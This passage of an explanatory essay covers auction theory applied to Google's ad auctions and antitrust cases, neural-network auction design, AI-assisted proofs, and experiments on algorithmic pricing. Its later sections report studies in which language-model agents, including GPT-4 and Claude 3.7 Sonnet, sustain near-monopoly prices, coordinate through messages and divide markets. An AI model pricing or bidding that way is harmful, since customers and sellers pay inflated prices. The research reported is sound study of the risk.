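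### Adjusting the price of a search ad

Under Google's generalized second-price rules, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead, so the price depends on how Google scores the runner-up. Mehta's opinion describes several settings, known as pricing knobs, that Google used to change those scores or the ranking.

One of them is called squashing, and it shrinks the advantage of ads that people are more likely to click. Suppose Ann bids $5 a click and 9 per cent of people who see her ad click on it. Ben bids $6, but only 4 per cent click on his. Google normally multiplies each bid by the click rate. In a simple form of squashing, it could multiply by the square root of the click rate instead:

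| | Ann's score | Ben's score | Ann's price per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 5 × 9 = 45 | 6 × 4 = 24 | 24 ÷ 9 = $2.67 |
| Squashed ranking | 5 × 3 = 15 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 12 ÷ 3 = $4.00 |

Ann wins either way, with the same ad and the same bid, but squashing raises her price by half. Myerson's optimal auction also handicaps a strong bidder to make her pay more. But if Google squashed so heavily that it ignored click rates altogether, Ben would win at $5 a click, and Google would earn less because so few people click on his ad. Two Yahoo researchers, Sébastien Lahaie and David Pennock, published an analysis of squashed rankings in 2007.

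Google also introduced randomised ranking, which sometimes swaps the top two ads when their scores are close. Suppose Ann's and Ben's ads have equal click rates, and Google swaps them half the time whenever the lower bid is more than 80 per cent of the higher one. Ben bids $4. Without randomisation, Ann can bid $4.50, take the top position every time and pay $4. With randomisation, that bid gets her the top position only half the time, and she has to bid $5 to be sure of it. If Google charges the lowest bid that would have guaranteed her the position, her price rises from $4 to $5, although Ben has not changed his bid.

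Jerry Dischler, who ran Google's advertising products, testified that Google had sometimes raised prices by about 5 per cent for the typical advertiser, and by as much as 10 per cent for some searches. The plaintiffs argued that a 2017 change, code-named Momiji, had inflated the runner-up's bid and so raised winners' prices by 15 per cent. These figures describe separate changes, so they can't be added to get a total overcharge.

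Mehta found that Google had charged prices above the competitive level and made monopoly profits from them. The US Department of Justice later reproduced the passages containing this finding in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*. Mehta saw little limit on Google's pricing except the risk of complaints and bad publicity. Google raised prices in small steps that advertisers could easily mistake for normal auction fluctuations.

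Advertisers also lost some of their ability to respond. Mehta found that Google had cut back its reports on which searches led to clicks, and had stopped letting advertisers opt out of keyword matching, which enters their ads in auctions for related searches. An advertiser who cannot see which searches waste money finds it harder to bid well. Matching also puts more bidders into each auction, which tends to raise the price most where there were few bidders before.

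Google argued that its ads had improved, making each click worth more, and that prices adjusted for quality had not risen as the plaintiffs claimed. Better ads could well explain part of a long-term rise in the price per click. But squashing and randomisation can raise the price of an ad that has not improved, as they do for Ann, and Mehta did not accept that quality accounted for the increases.

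### Display advertising and its intermediaries

A display ad usually passes through three systems. The advertiser bids through a buying tool, such as Google Ads. An exchange, such as Google's AdX, collects bids from several tools and holds an auction. The publisher's ad server then chooses between the winning bid and other offers. Google's ad server was called DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP).

According to the US Department of Justice's (2025) proposed final judgment, Judge Brinkema found that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in ad servers and exchanges and illegally tied its ad server, DFP, to its exchange, AdX. DFP had more than 90 per cent of its market worldwide. AdX kept 20 per cent of what buyers paid, and Tech Policy Press quotes the judge's finding that Google was unwilling to lower this fee even as other exchanges cut theirs. She rejected the claim that Google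 also monopolised a separate market for advertisers' buying networks.

Google used three programmes to adjust bids, fees and reserves. Much of what the public knows about them comes from complaints that quote Google's internal documents, filed by the Justice Department and a group of states led by Texas. Google disputes the plaintiffs' account of the programmes' purpose and effects.

### Project Bernanke

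From 2013, Project Bernanke changed the bids that Google Ads sent to AdX, which held second-price auctions at the time. Google Ads represented many advertisers and normally submitted its two highest bids. When both were higher than anyone else's, the lower one set the price, so Google's clients were bidding against each other.

According to the plaintiffs, Google Ads lowered or withheld the second bid in some auctions, so the publisher received less. It still charged the winning advertiser based on the original second bid, and put the difference into a pool. It then used the pool to raise its clients' bids in auctions they would otherwise have lost.

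Suppose Google's clients bid $10 and $8 for a thousand impressions, and a client of another buying tool bids $5. For three other batches of a thousand, Google's best bid is $6 and the other tool's client bids $7. Leaving fees aside:

| | Ordinary auction | With Bernanke |
|---|---|---|
| First batch: Google's client pays | $8 | $8 |
| First batch: publisher receives | $8 | $5 |
| Each later batch: winner | The other tool's client | Google's client |
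| Each later batch: winner pays | $6 | $6 |
| Each later batch: publisher receives | $6 | $7 |
| All four batches: publishers receive | $26 | $26 |

Google takes $3 from the first sale and spends $1 of it on each of the other three. Publishers as a group get the same total, but the first publisher loses $3 and the others gain $1 each. Google's tool wins four batches instead of one and earns its commission on all of them. The other tool loses three sales that its client would have won by bidding more.

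A bidding ring also withholds the second bid. Its members agree that only the strongest of them will bid seriously, so the price falls to the best bid from outside the ring. Here the advertisers had made no such agreement, and the saving went to Google, which bid for them.

The programme required good predictions of rival bids. If Google raised its bid when the best outside bid was $12, it would lose anyway or spend too much of the pool. Google made these predictions from records of past bids on AdX, including those from buyers who used other tools. Those tools had access only to their own bids and results.

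In a 2013 presentation, Google estimated that Bernanke would bring in $230 million that year. The figure is an internal forecast of Google's gain, so it does not show how much publishers lost. In its 2021 answer to the Texas case, Google acknowledged that the project existed and that it had not told publishers how it worked. It denied doing anything improper and compared its data to what other buying tools hold. The data were not really comparable, because no other tool also ran an exchange with as many sales as AdX. Google has also defended such programmes as helping publishers sell more impressions, which can be true of many publishers even while others lose.

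### Dynamic Revenue Share

Dynamic Revenue Share, introduced in the mid-2010s, varied AdX's fee from one impression to the next. Suppose a buyer bids $6 on AdX and another exchange offers the publisher $5. After AdX's usual 20 per cent fee, the publisher would get $4.80, so AdX would lose the sale. If AdX cuts its fee to just under $1, it can pay the publisher slightly more than $5 and win.

In the programme's first version, Google gave up part of its fee on such sales. Later it recovered the money by charging more than 20 per cent where competition was weaker. On another $6 sale, it might keep $1.40 and pay the publisher $4.60. Across the two sales, AdX has then taken $2.40 out of $12, which is its advertised 20 per cent.

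Whether the publisher gains depends on what would have happened to the first impression. If the other exchange had bought it, the publisher would have received $5 + $4.80 = $9.80 from the two sales, but now receives $9.60. If the $5 was only the publisher's minimum price and nobody else wanted the impression, the publisher would have received $4.80, so the programme doubles its income. Google stressed the second case, in which the programme completes sales that would otherwise fail, while the plaintiffs stressed the first, in which a rival exchange loses a sale it would have won if Google's fee had been fixed.

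A rival exchange could have varied its own fee, but less precisely. Under a policy called Last Look, Google's ad server showed AdX the best competing offer before AdX had to commit to a bid. An earlier policy, First Look, let AdX buy an impression before other exchanges could bid for it in real time. Brinkema's liability ruling covered both policies. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists them among those that disadvantaged competitors and manipulated auctions in favour of Google's business.

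France's competition authority had already found in 2021 that AdX used rival exchanges' prices, which it learned through Google's ad server, to vary its commission according to how strongly those exchanges were competing. Google did not contest the facts and agreed to a fine of €220 million.

### Reserve Price Optimization

Reserve Price Optimization was closest to Yahoo's experiment, but it set a different reserve for each buyer. AdX predicted from a buyer's past bids how much that buyer would pay, and raised the reserve towards that amount. If Ann usually bid $10 and the next bid was $4, she would normally pay $4, but a personal reserve of $8 would raise her price to $8.

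With such a reserve, a bidder can no longer safely bid her true value. Suppose AdX sets Ann's reserve at 80 per cent of her usual bid. If she always bids her true value of $10, she pays $8 and gains $2. If she always bids $6, she pays $4.80 and gains $5.20, but she loses any impression for which somebody else bids between $6 and $10. Myerson's formula does not account for this incentive to bid low.

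The money went from advertisers to publishers and to Google, which took a fee. Google described the programme as a way to earn publishers more, which is plausible given how much reserves raised revenue in Choi and Mela's experiments. The plaintiffs objected mainly to its secrecy. They say Google launched the programme in 2015 and announced it only in 2016, so for about a year advertisers kept bidding their true values in auctions where doing so could cost them money.

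The courts have not settled how much all these programmes cost publishers and advertisers. Publishers including Gannett and the Daily Mail are seeking damages in New York. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they have asked the judge not to postpone their trial while Google appeals the Virginia ruling.

### The change to first-price auctions

During 2019 Google moved AdX from second-price to first-price auctions, after most other exchanges had already done so. Google said the change would make the market simpler and fairer. It ended Last Look at the same time.

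Auction theory gives a good reason for the change. In a sealed second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid and has to trust the auctioneer to report it truthfully. If Ann bids $10 and Ben bids $6, a dishonest auctioneer can claim that somebody bid $9, and Ann cannot tell. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) considers sealed-bid auctions that maximise revenue in a standard model and charge only the winners. It proves that the first-price auction is the only one of these in which the auctioneer cannot profit from a lie that a bidder would fail to notice. Ann would notice an overcharge in a first-price auction because the price is her own bid.

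The new format also ended Bernanke's original method of lowering the price, because the second-highest bid no longer set the price. The plaintiffs allege that Google replaced Bernanke with Alchemist, a version suited to first-price auctions.

But first-price rules make information about rivals more valuable, because a bidder has to predict what they will bid. Advertisers using Google Ads did not have to learn this, because Google's software lowered their bids for them. Google also gave AdX buyers some information after each auction about what they would have needed to bid to win, which reduced Google's advantage but did not remove it.

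In the same year, Google introduced Unified Pricing Rules, which required publishers to set the same minimum price for every buyer. Publishers had often set higher minimums for Google's buyers, partly to protect rival exchanges and partly because they suspected that Google's better information let its buyers pick out the most valuable impressions cheaply. A seller may earn more by setting different minimums for different buyers, as AdX itself had just been doing with Reserve Price Optimization. Google defended the rules as a simplification, and they have some appeal as equal treatment. Montoya includes them among the policies that gave Google control over how publishers priced their ad space.

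### How much came from theory

Economists had published nearly all the theory, from optimal reserve prices to bidding rings, before Google applied it. Theory helped Google see which quantity to change. Someone who understands a second-price auction knows that the runner-up's score sets the price, and that an intermediary with the top two bids can gain by hiding one of them. A company with enough data might have discovered this by experimenting, but probably more slowly.

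The rest of the advantage came from Google's data and market position, which rivals could not copy by reading the same papers. Another buying tool could have withheld its clients' second bids, but without AdX's records it would have known less about where to spend the savings. Another exchange could have varied its fee, but it would not have known the best competing offer. If it had tried to recover its discounts by charging more elsewhere, it would have risked losing the publishers it charged more. AdX faced less of that risk because many publishers needed it to reach the advertisers who used Google Ads.

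The 20 per cent fee is the clearest evidence that market position mattered, because charging it required no auction theory. Competing exchanges lowered their fees, but AdX did not have to. In search, Google could keep the gains from squashing because most advertisers had nowhere else to reach so many people. A small search engine using the same formula might have driven them away.

Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, argues that the auction data was worth more to Google than its revenue from display ads (Rijo, 2026, *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes*). Kint represents companies with a stake in the case, but Bernanke and Dynamic Revenue Share support part of his argument, because both depended on knowing other people's bids.

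Market position and exclusive data probably produced most of Google's advantage, and auction theory probably let Google extract more from them. Nobody can say exactly how much each source contributed, because Google did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the theory from that of the data. The early search auction also helped Google grow before it had much market power, because it took click rates into account and so made better use of each page than Overture's first auction did.

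### Remedies and appeals

Both American judges declined to break Google up. In the search case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) restricted exclusive distribution deals and required Google to share some search data with competitors. It also required Google to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that Google cannot use such changes to raise prices quietly. It did not require Google to give advertisers more detailed data about individual searches.

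Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department and the states want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google replies that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies.

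In the display case, the Justice Department wanted Google to sell AdX and its ad server. Brinkema refused to order the sale on 2 September 2026, in a decision that the court released two weeks later (Kirkwood, 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*). She ordered changes in Google's conduct instead. She also rejected a proposal to make the ad server's auction logic open source (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). Open code would have let publishers check how the server chose between offers, but not what Google could learn from the bids. The Justice Department called the remedies substantial but left open whether it would appeal her refusal to break up Google (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*).

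The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own display advertising services. Part of its case was that Google's ad server gave AdX the value of the best rival bid in advance. Unlike Brinkema, the Commission found that Google was also dominant in tools for buying ads, where Bernanke operated. The Commission's view was that Google could end its conflict of interest only by selling part of the business (Constantin, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, 2026). But it had asked Google to propose its own solution first, and in September 2026 it had still not decided whether to order a sale (Euractiv, *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités*, 2026).

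## Auctions designed and played by learning algorithms

In most of the cases so far, people who knew both the theory and the market worked out how to apply the theory. Milgrom wrote the activity rule, SpectrumCo's advisers chose when to make a jump bid, and economists at Yahoo applied Myerson's formula to its keywords. Since 2017 researchers have tested how much of this work software can do by itself. Some programs design auctions or prove theorems about them, while others learn to set prices and bid.

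### Learning an auction from examples

Myerson's formula gives the best auction for one item. Finding the best way to sell several items is much harder, even with a single buyer. Suppose a buyer's values for two items are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Selling each item at 0.50, its best separate price, earns 0.50 on average. Charging 0.67 for one item or 0.86 for both earns 0.55, the most any mechanism can earn. With two bidders and two items, economists still had no general solution after more than thirty years.

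In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) used neural networks to design auctions. A neural network is a formula that a computer adjusts in many small steps. Their system, RegretNet, has two networks that both take the bids as input. The allocation network calculates each bidder's chance of getting each item. The payment network calculates what fraction of the reported value of those items the bidder pays. This fraction never exceeds one, so an honest bidder cannot expect to lose money.

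If training rewarded revenue alone, the networks would charge everyone the full value they report, and real bidders would respond by lying. Dütting and colleagues therefore measure each bidder's regret, which is the most she could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay the same:

regretᵢ = average of [i's gain from her best false report − i's gain from honesty].

If Ann bids her true value of $90 in a first-price auction, she gains nothing. If $61 would have been enough to win, she could have gained $29 by bidding that instead, so her regret is $29. In a second-price auction, her regret from bidding honestly is always zero.

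During training, the computer draws values from a distribution that the researchers have chosen. It searches for each bidder's most profitable lie, then adjusts both networks to raise revenue and reduce regret. If regret persists, its weight in the calculation grows. Dütting and colleagues trained on 640,000 sets of values and tested on 10,000 new ones:

| Setting | Benchmark revenue | Learned revenue |
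|---|---|---|
| One buyer, two items worth 0–1 each | 0.550 (proved optimum) | 0.554 |
| One buyer, items worth 4–16 and 4–7 | 9.781 (proved optimum) | 9.734 |
| Two bidders, two items worth 0–1 each | 0.862 (best earlier computed auction) | 0.878 |
| Two bidders, two items, separate values for the pair | 2.765 (best earlier computed auction) | 2.871 |

Regret, the amount a bidder could still gain by lying, was below 0.001 in all four. That small gain explains how a learned auction could earn slightly more than the best auction that gives bidders no reason to lie. The method also produced auctions for five bidders and ten items in less than 13 hours, a much larger problem than any theorists had solved.

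RegretNet's weakness is that its auctions only approximately remove the incentive to lie. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that regret, the most a bidder could gain by lying, can only be measured by searching for profitable lies, and the search may miss one. Dütting and colleagues also built networks that rule out profitable lies completely, but *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) notes that these work only with one bidder or one item.

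Later work has tried to fill such gaps. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) covers bidders whose values are correlated, and allows formal verification of the learned auction. But the method needs the exact distribution of values, while RegretNet needs only samples from it.

Dütting and colleagues were testing a method, so they could invent their distribution. A company that wanted to use RegretNet would have to estimate one from real bids, as Yahoo did.

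In newer work, a language model decides the allocation. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains one to write advertisements into a chatbot's answers, based on the bids and how well each ad suits the conversation. Its designers chose the objectives and used a second language model to simulate the users. Advertisers pay what they bid, so bidding their true value is not a dominant strategy.

### Mechanisms and proofs found by AI in 2025 and 2026

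Programs can also search for mechanisms written as computer code. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) deals with choosing sites for public facilities when residents may lie about where they live. A language model writes many rules, a scoring program tests them, and the model then writes variations on the best ones. People supplied the scoring formula and the test problems.

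AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works in much the same way, though its users also give the language model expert advice, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *A New Lower Bound for the Random Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2026) applied it to a simple trading rule, in which a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. AlphaEvolve found a strange new pair of value distributions for which the possible gain from trade is 2.0749 times what the rule achieves, compared with about 2.02 in the worst case known before. The researchers chose the rule and the measure of failure.

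AI systems have also begun to prove theorems about auctions and matching, and they improved quickly during 2026. In February, *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) described how Google's Gemini extended a theorem about auctions for AI-written text from rational bids (fractions of whole numbers) to all real-numbered bids. Researchers set the task, guided the model and selected among its attempts. In June, *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026) compared a language model with a first-year PhD student on an open problem and judged the model slightly less effective.

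In *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026), Dirk Bergemann and his co-authors describe a turning point. In May, GPT-5.5 found a counterexample to a claim they had hoped to prove. In August, they gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra their research notes, conjectures and partial proofs, and it proved one of the conjectures after working for 30 hours in a single session.

By November, AI systems were supplying central ideas. *Regret Bounds for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies how an intermediary can learn the most profitable prices to offer a buyer and a seller. A team of GPT-6 Astra agents proposed its key lemma after one of the authors gave them the existing proofs and a long record of failed approaches. *A Sub-$3^n$ Upper Bound on the Number of Stable Matchings* (2026) proves a limit on how many stable matchings a market can have with n participants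 on each side. Its authors had proved a limit of 3.82ⁿ without AI. GPT-6 Astra then helped them generalise part of the argument, which lowered the limit to 2.999ⁿ.

The division of labour between researchers and AI varies. For *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026), researchers conceived two of the three main theorems and the key steps of their proofs, while GPT-6 Pro wrote out the details and did much of the technical work on the third theorem. For *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026), ChatGPT produced the first versions of several examples that show how badly auctions can perform when bidders have budgets. The example for the GSP auction, used in search advertising, took extensive discussion with the researchers.

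People do not always understand the results that AI systems produce for them. *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026) is about someone who must accept or refuse each offer as it arrives but can choose the order in which offers come. AI systems built a method that guarantees more than 74.5 per cent of what a person who knew every offer in advance would get. The proof is rigorous, but the researchers write that they do not yet understand the construction conceptually. For *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* (2026), AI systems suggested slightly stronger results, but the researchers left them out because the arguments were obscure and added no insight.

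AI also helps check older theory. *EconCSLib* (2026) uses it to translate economics papers into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. In one paper, this revealed an apparently missing factor of 2 in a printed formula, though the corrected formula still supports the paper's main result.

The software now does a large part of the theorist's job, but in all this work people chose the question and the assumptions about the market. To apply a theorem about bidders with budgets, somebody still has to find out which bidders in a real auction have budgets and how large those budgets are.

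### Learning to keep prices high

Other programs receive no theory and learn only by playing. The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two simulated firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In every period, each firm chooses one of 15 prices, and a fixed formula determines how much customers buy. If each firm charged its most profitable price given the other's price, both would charge 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92.

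Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple method of trial and error. Its program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms could have charged last time and a column for every price it could charge next, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates the entry it has just used:

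new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 6.00, the firm's profit is 0.30 and the best entry in the next row is 6.20. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 6.20) = 6.03. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It also tries random prices, often at first and less often over time.

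Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured the profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The average gain was 85 per cent in the main experiment and between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of learning speeds and amounts of experimentation. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

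They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by cutting its own price to about 1.54. The two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut lowered the total profit of the program that made it.

Most of the gain disappeared when the programs could not remember past prices or gave little weight to future profit. Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence that the programs had learned to sustain high prices by punishing price cuts. Nobody had instructed them to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices.

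### Learning to bid low

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tried a simpler kind of Q-learning in auctions. Two programs bid repeatedly, in multiples of 0.05, for an item worth 1 to each. Each program tracked only how well its own bids had done, not what the other had bid. In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays the highest bid or the second-highest.

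Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. Under second-price rules, the learning algorithms came to bid close to 0.95. Under first-price rules, the average bid was 0.24, so the seller earned about three-quarters less.

The difference comes from what happens after one program tries a higher bid. Suppose both are bidding 0.20 and one tries 0.40. Under first-price rules it wins but pays 0.40, and it soon learns that 0.25 would win for less. Its bid drifts back down, and the two can settle at a low price again. Under second-price rules it pays its rival's 0.20 whether it bids 0.25 or 0.95, so it saves nothing by lowering its bid.

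The seller can fix this by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose both programs were bidding 0.30 and one has moved to 0.40. The other may still have a high estimate of the profit from bidding 0.30, based on earlier auctions, and go back to that bid later. If it gets the extra information after every auction, it can calculate that 0.30 would now lose and lower its estimate. In the simulations, this made first-price bidding competitive again. Google gave AdX buyers the same information.

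### Language models as sellers and bidders

Unlike Q-learning, which starts from nothing and needs a very long time to learn, language models start with a great deal of knowledge from their training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used GPT-4 to run both firms in Calvano and colleagues' market. They have since added experiments with newer models.

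In each of 300 periods, the model received the firm's production cost, a maximum price, the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods, and the notes it had written in the previous period. Nobody told it the demand formula, or that its competitor was a computer program.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they told the model to seek the highest possible long-run profit. In the first, they repeated that it should not do anything to undermine profitability, and in the second, they reminded it that pricing below its competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level in both cases, but the first set led to much higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly.

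An instruction to prefer profit sooner rather than later should make high prices harder to sustain, but when Fish and colleagues added it to the second set, it had almost no effect. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment on GPT-5.2 with the first instructions. Their figures allow a comparison on Calvano and colleagues' scale:

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 0% |
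| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 55% |
| The same, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 43% |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 100% |

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to points early in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. The model's reasoning about avoiding a price war therefore seems to partly explain the high prices.

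They also had two GPT-4 bidders compete in first-price auctions for an item worth the same to both. When the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, leaving the seller about 77 per cent. When the instructions instead mentioned that higher bids win more often, each bidder's average profit was only 0.6 per cent. The bidders learned after each auction what bid would have been enough to win. The same information had made Q-learning bidders competitive, so a remedy that works on one kind of software may fail on another.

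Later experiments have given language models more freedom. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a market where buyers and sellers both make offers. Sellers coordinated more when they could send each other messages. Regulatory oversight reduced coordination, but pressure to make money quickly could sustain it. The sellers who coordinated more often earned less overall. According to a literature review in *Institutional AI* (2026), language models running firms that sell several products have also divided markets among themselves without communicating.

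Researchers now use these markets to test regulations. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), for example, repeats Fish and colleagues' design before trying out remedies.

### Would this happen in a real market?

The most obvious objection to the Q-learning results is that the programs take too long to learn. With moderate settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, so a million periods would take more than a century.

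Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. When they tested the second idea by giving trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each original pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models weaken the objection much further, since they reached high prices within 300 periods.

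The results also depend on the choice of algorithm. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews studies in which high prices disappear when programs keep experimenting enough, or break down when the programs are moved to a market they weren't trained in. It finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices. For auctions, *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) ties Banchio and Skrzypacz's result to specific versions of Q-learning.

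Economists also disagree about whether the programs really collude. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishments, then switched off learning and tested the finished strategies. They concluded that high prices survive because the programs never try profitable price cuts. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' calculation that most programs could gain less than 0.5 per cent by switching to the best reply. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions Q-learning firms get stuck at high prices once they stop experimenting, which supports a simpler explanation than punishment.

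Customers pay the same high price under either explanation, but the difference matters to the firms. If punishment does not protect the high price, a smarter competitor can undercut it and take the profit. Fish and colleagues saw something like this when they paired models with different instructions, and the model that priced lower earned more.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because adopters may differ from other stations, they also used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to separate the software's effect from local conditions. In the working-paper version, they report that adoption raised margins by 9 per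 cent, but only where a station had competitors. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28 per cent if both did.

This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to compete with each other. It is stronger evidence than any simulation, although it does not show what the software did or whether people at the companies intended the result. The increase took a couple of years to appear, which suggests that the real programs learned much faster than simulated Q-learning.

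### What the software needed

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed only a list of possible prices, the last price each firm had charged, and their own profits. Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidding programs needed less information. Both gained at the expense of simulated customers or sellers, although neither had a theorem, an adviser or any data about people. Researchers had to choose the learning method and its settings, and build a market that gave the programs hundreds of thousands of chances to learn.

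In a real market, that feedback would come from people. A petrol station's profit depends on how drivers respond to its prices, so a program that learns from profit also learns something about drivers, even if nobody gives it a description of them. It may learn only which prices are profitable, without representing why.

The experiments with language models do not show what software can do without knowledge of people, because these models learn from human writing. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 sellers that had not yet seen any market data whether pricing below a competitor would usually sell more. The sellers answered yes in all 40 tests.

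## What made the theory usable in these cases

Anyone could read auction and matching theory in the journals. Some of those who used it gained hundreds of millions of dollars, while others sold licences for almost nothing. Six conditions might explain the difference:

- Rules: the market has written rules, and somebody enforces them.
- Payoffs: the people applying the theory can measure how well they did.
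- Data: they have good records of how participants behave.
- Feedback: they can test a plan before much depends on it, or correct it quickly.
- Translators: experts who know both the theory and the market turn one into usable rules or bids.
- Authority: the people applying the theory can change the rules.

The first nine cases below succeeded, at least for whoever applied the theory or ran the software, and the last four raised little money or had to be rerun.

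| Case | Rules | Payoffs | Data | Feedback | Translators | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American spectrum, 1994 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpectrumCo, 2006 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Television incentive auction, 2016–17 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| British 3G, 2000 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medical match, 1998 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
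| Kidney exchange | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Yahoo's reserve prices, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's advertising auctions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated pricing programs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| New Zealand spectrum, 1989–90 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Australian television, 1993 | No | Partly | No | No | Unknown | Yes |
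| Dutch 3G, 2000 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Swiss 3G, 2000 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Unknown | No |

(Governments get "partly" for payoffs because they can count revenue but can't see whether a licence went to the company that valued it most.)

Feedback is the only factor that cleanly separates the successes from the failures. The FCC tried out its rules on students, Yahoo kept a control group, and SpectrumCo saw everyone's bids after each round. The four governments that failed discovered the faults in their rules by selling valuable licences under them. But a government that spends two years testing, as Britain did, is probably careful about everything else too, so some of the credit given to testing may belong to general diligence. Denmark's 3G sale also did well at the first attempt, though its designers could learn from eight earlier European auctions.

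All the successes had written rules and payoffs that someone could at least partly measure, but so did most of the failures. Enforcement varied more. Australia let bidders default without penalty, and the Dutch government did nothing when one bidder threatened another. Among the successes, kidney exchange has the weakest enforcement, since no contract can bind a donor and hospitals can withhold their easiest-to-match pairs. It also arranges far fewer transplants than it could.

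Rich data were essential to Yahoo and Google. The FCC had no record of anyone bidding under its 1994 rules, so Plott's laboratory experiments supplied substitute data. Every success in a real market also involved people who translated the theory into practice. The simulated pricing programs had no such help, but they learned over hundreds of thousands of rounds. Expert advice helps only if decision-makers listen to it. The Dutch government went ahead with its auction even though Klemperer and Maasland had predicted it would fail.

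Authority mattered to designers but not to bidders, since SpectrumCo saved money under rules it could not change. Roth cites California's wholesale electricity market as a case where designers controlled only part of a market. Economists helped design it, but regulators kept control of the price that consumers paid. Wholesale prices rose far above that price and brought the utilities to the verge of bankruptcy.

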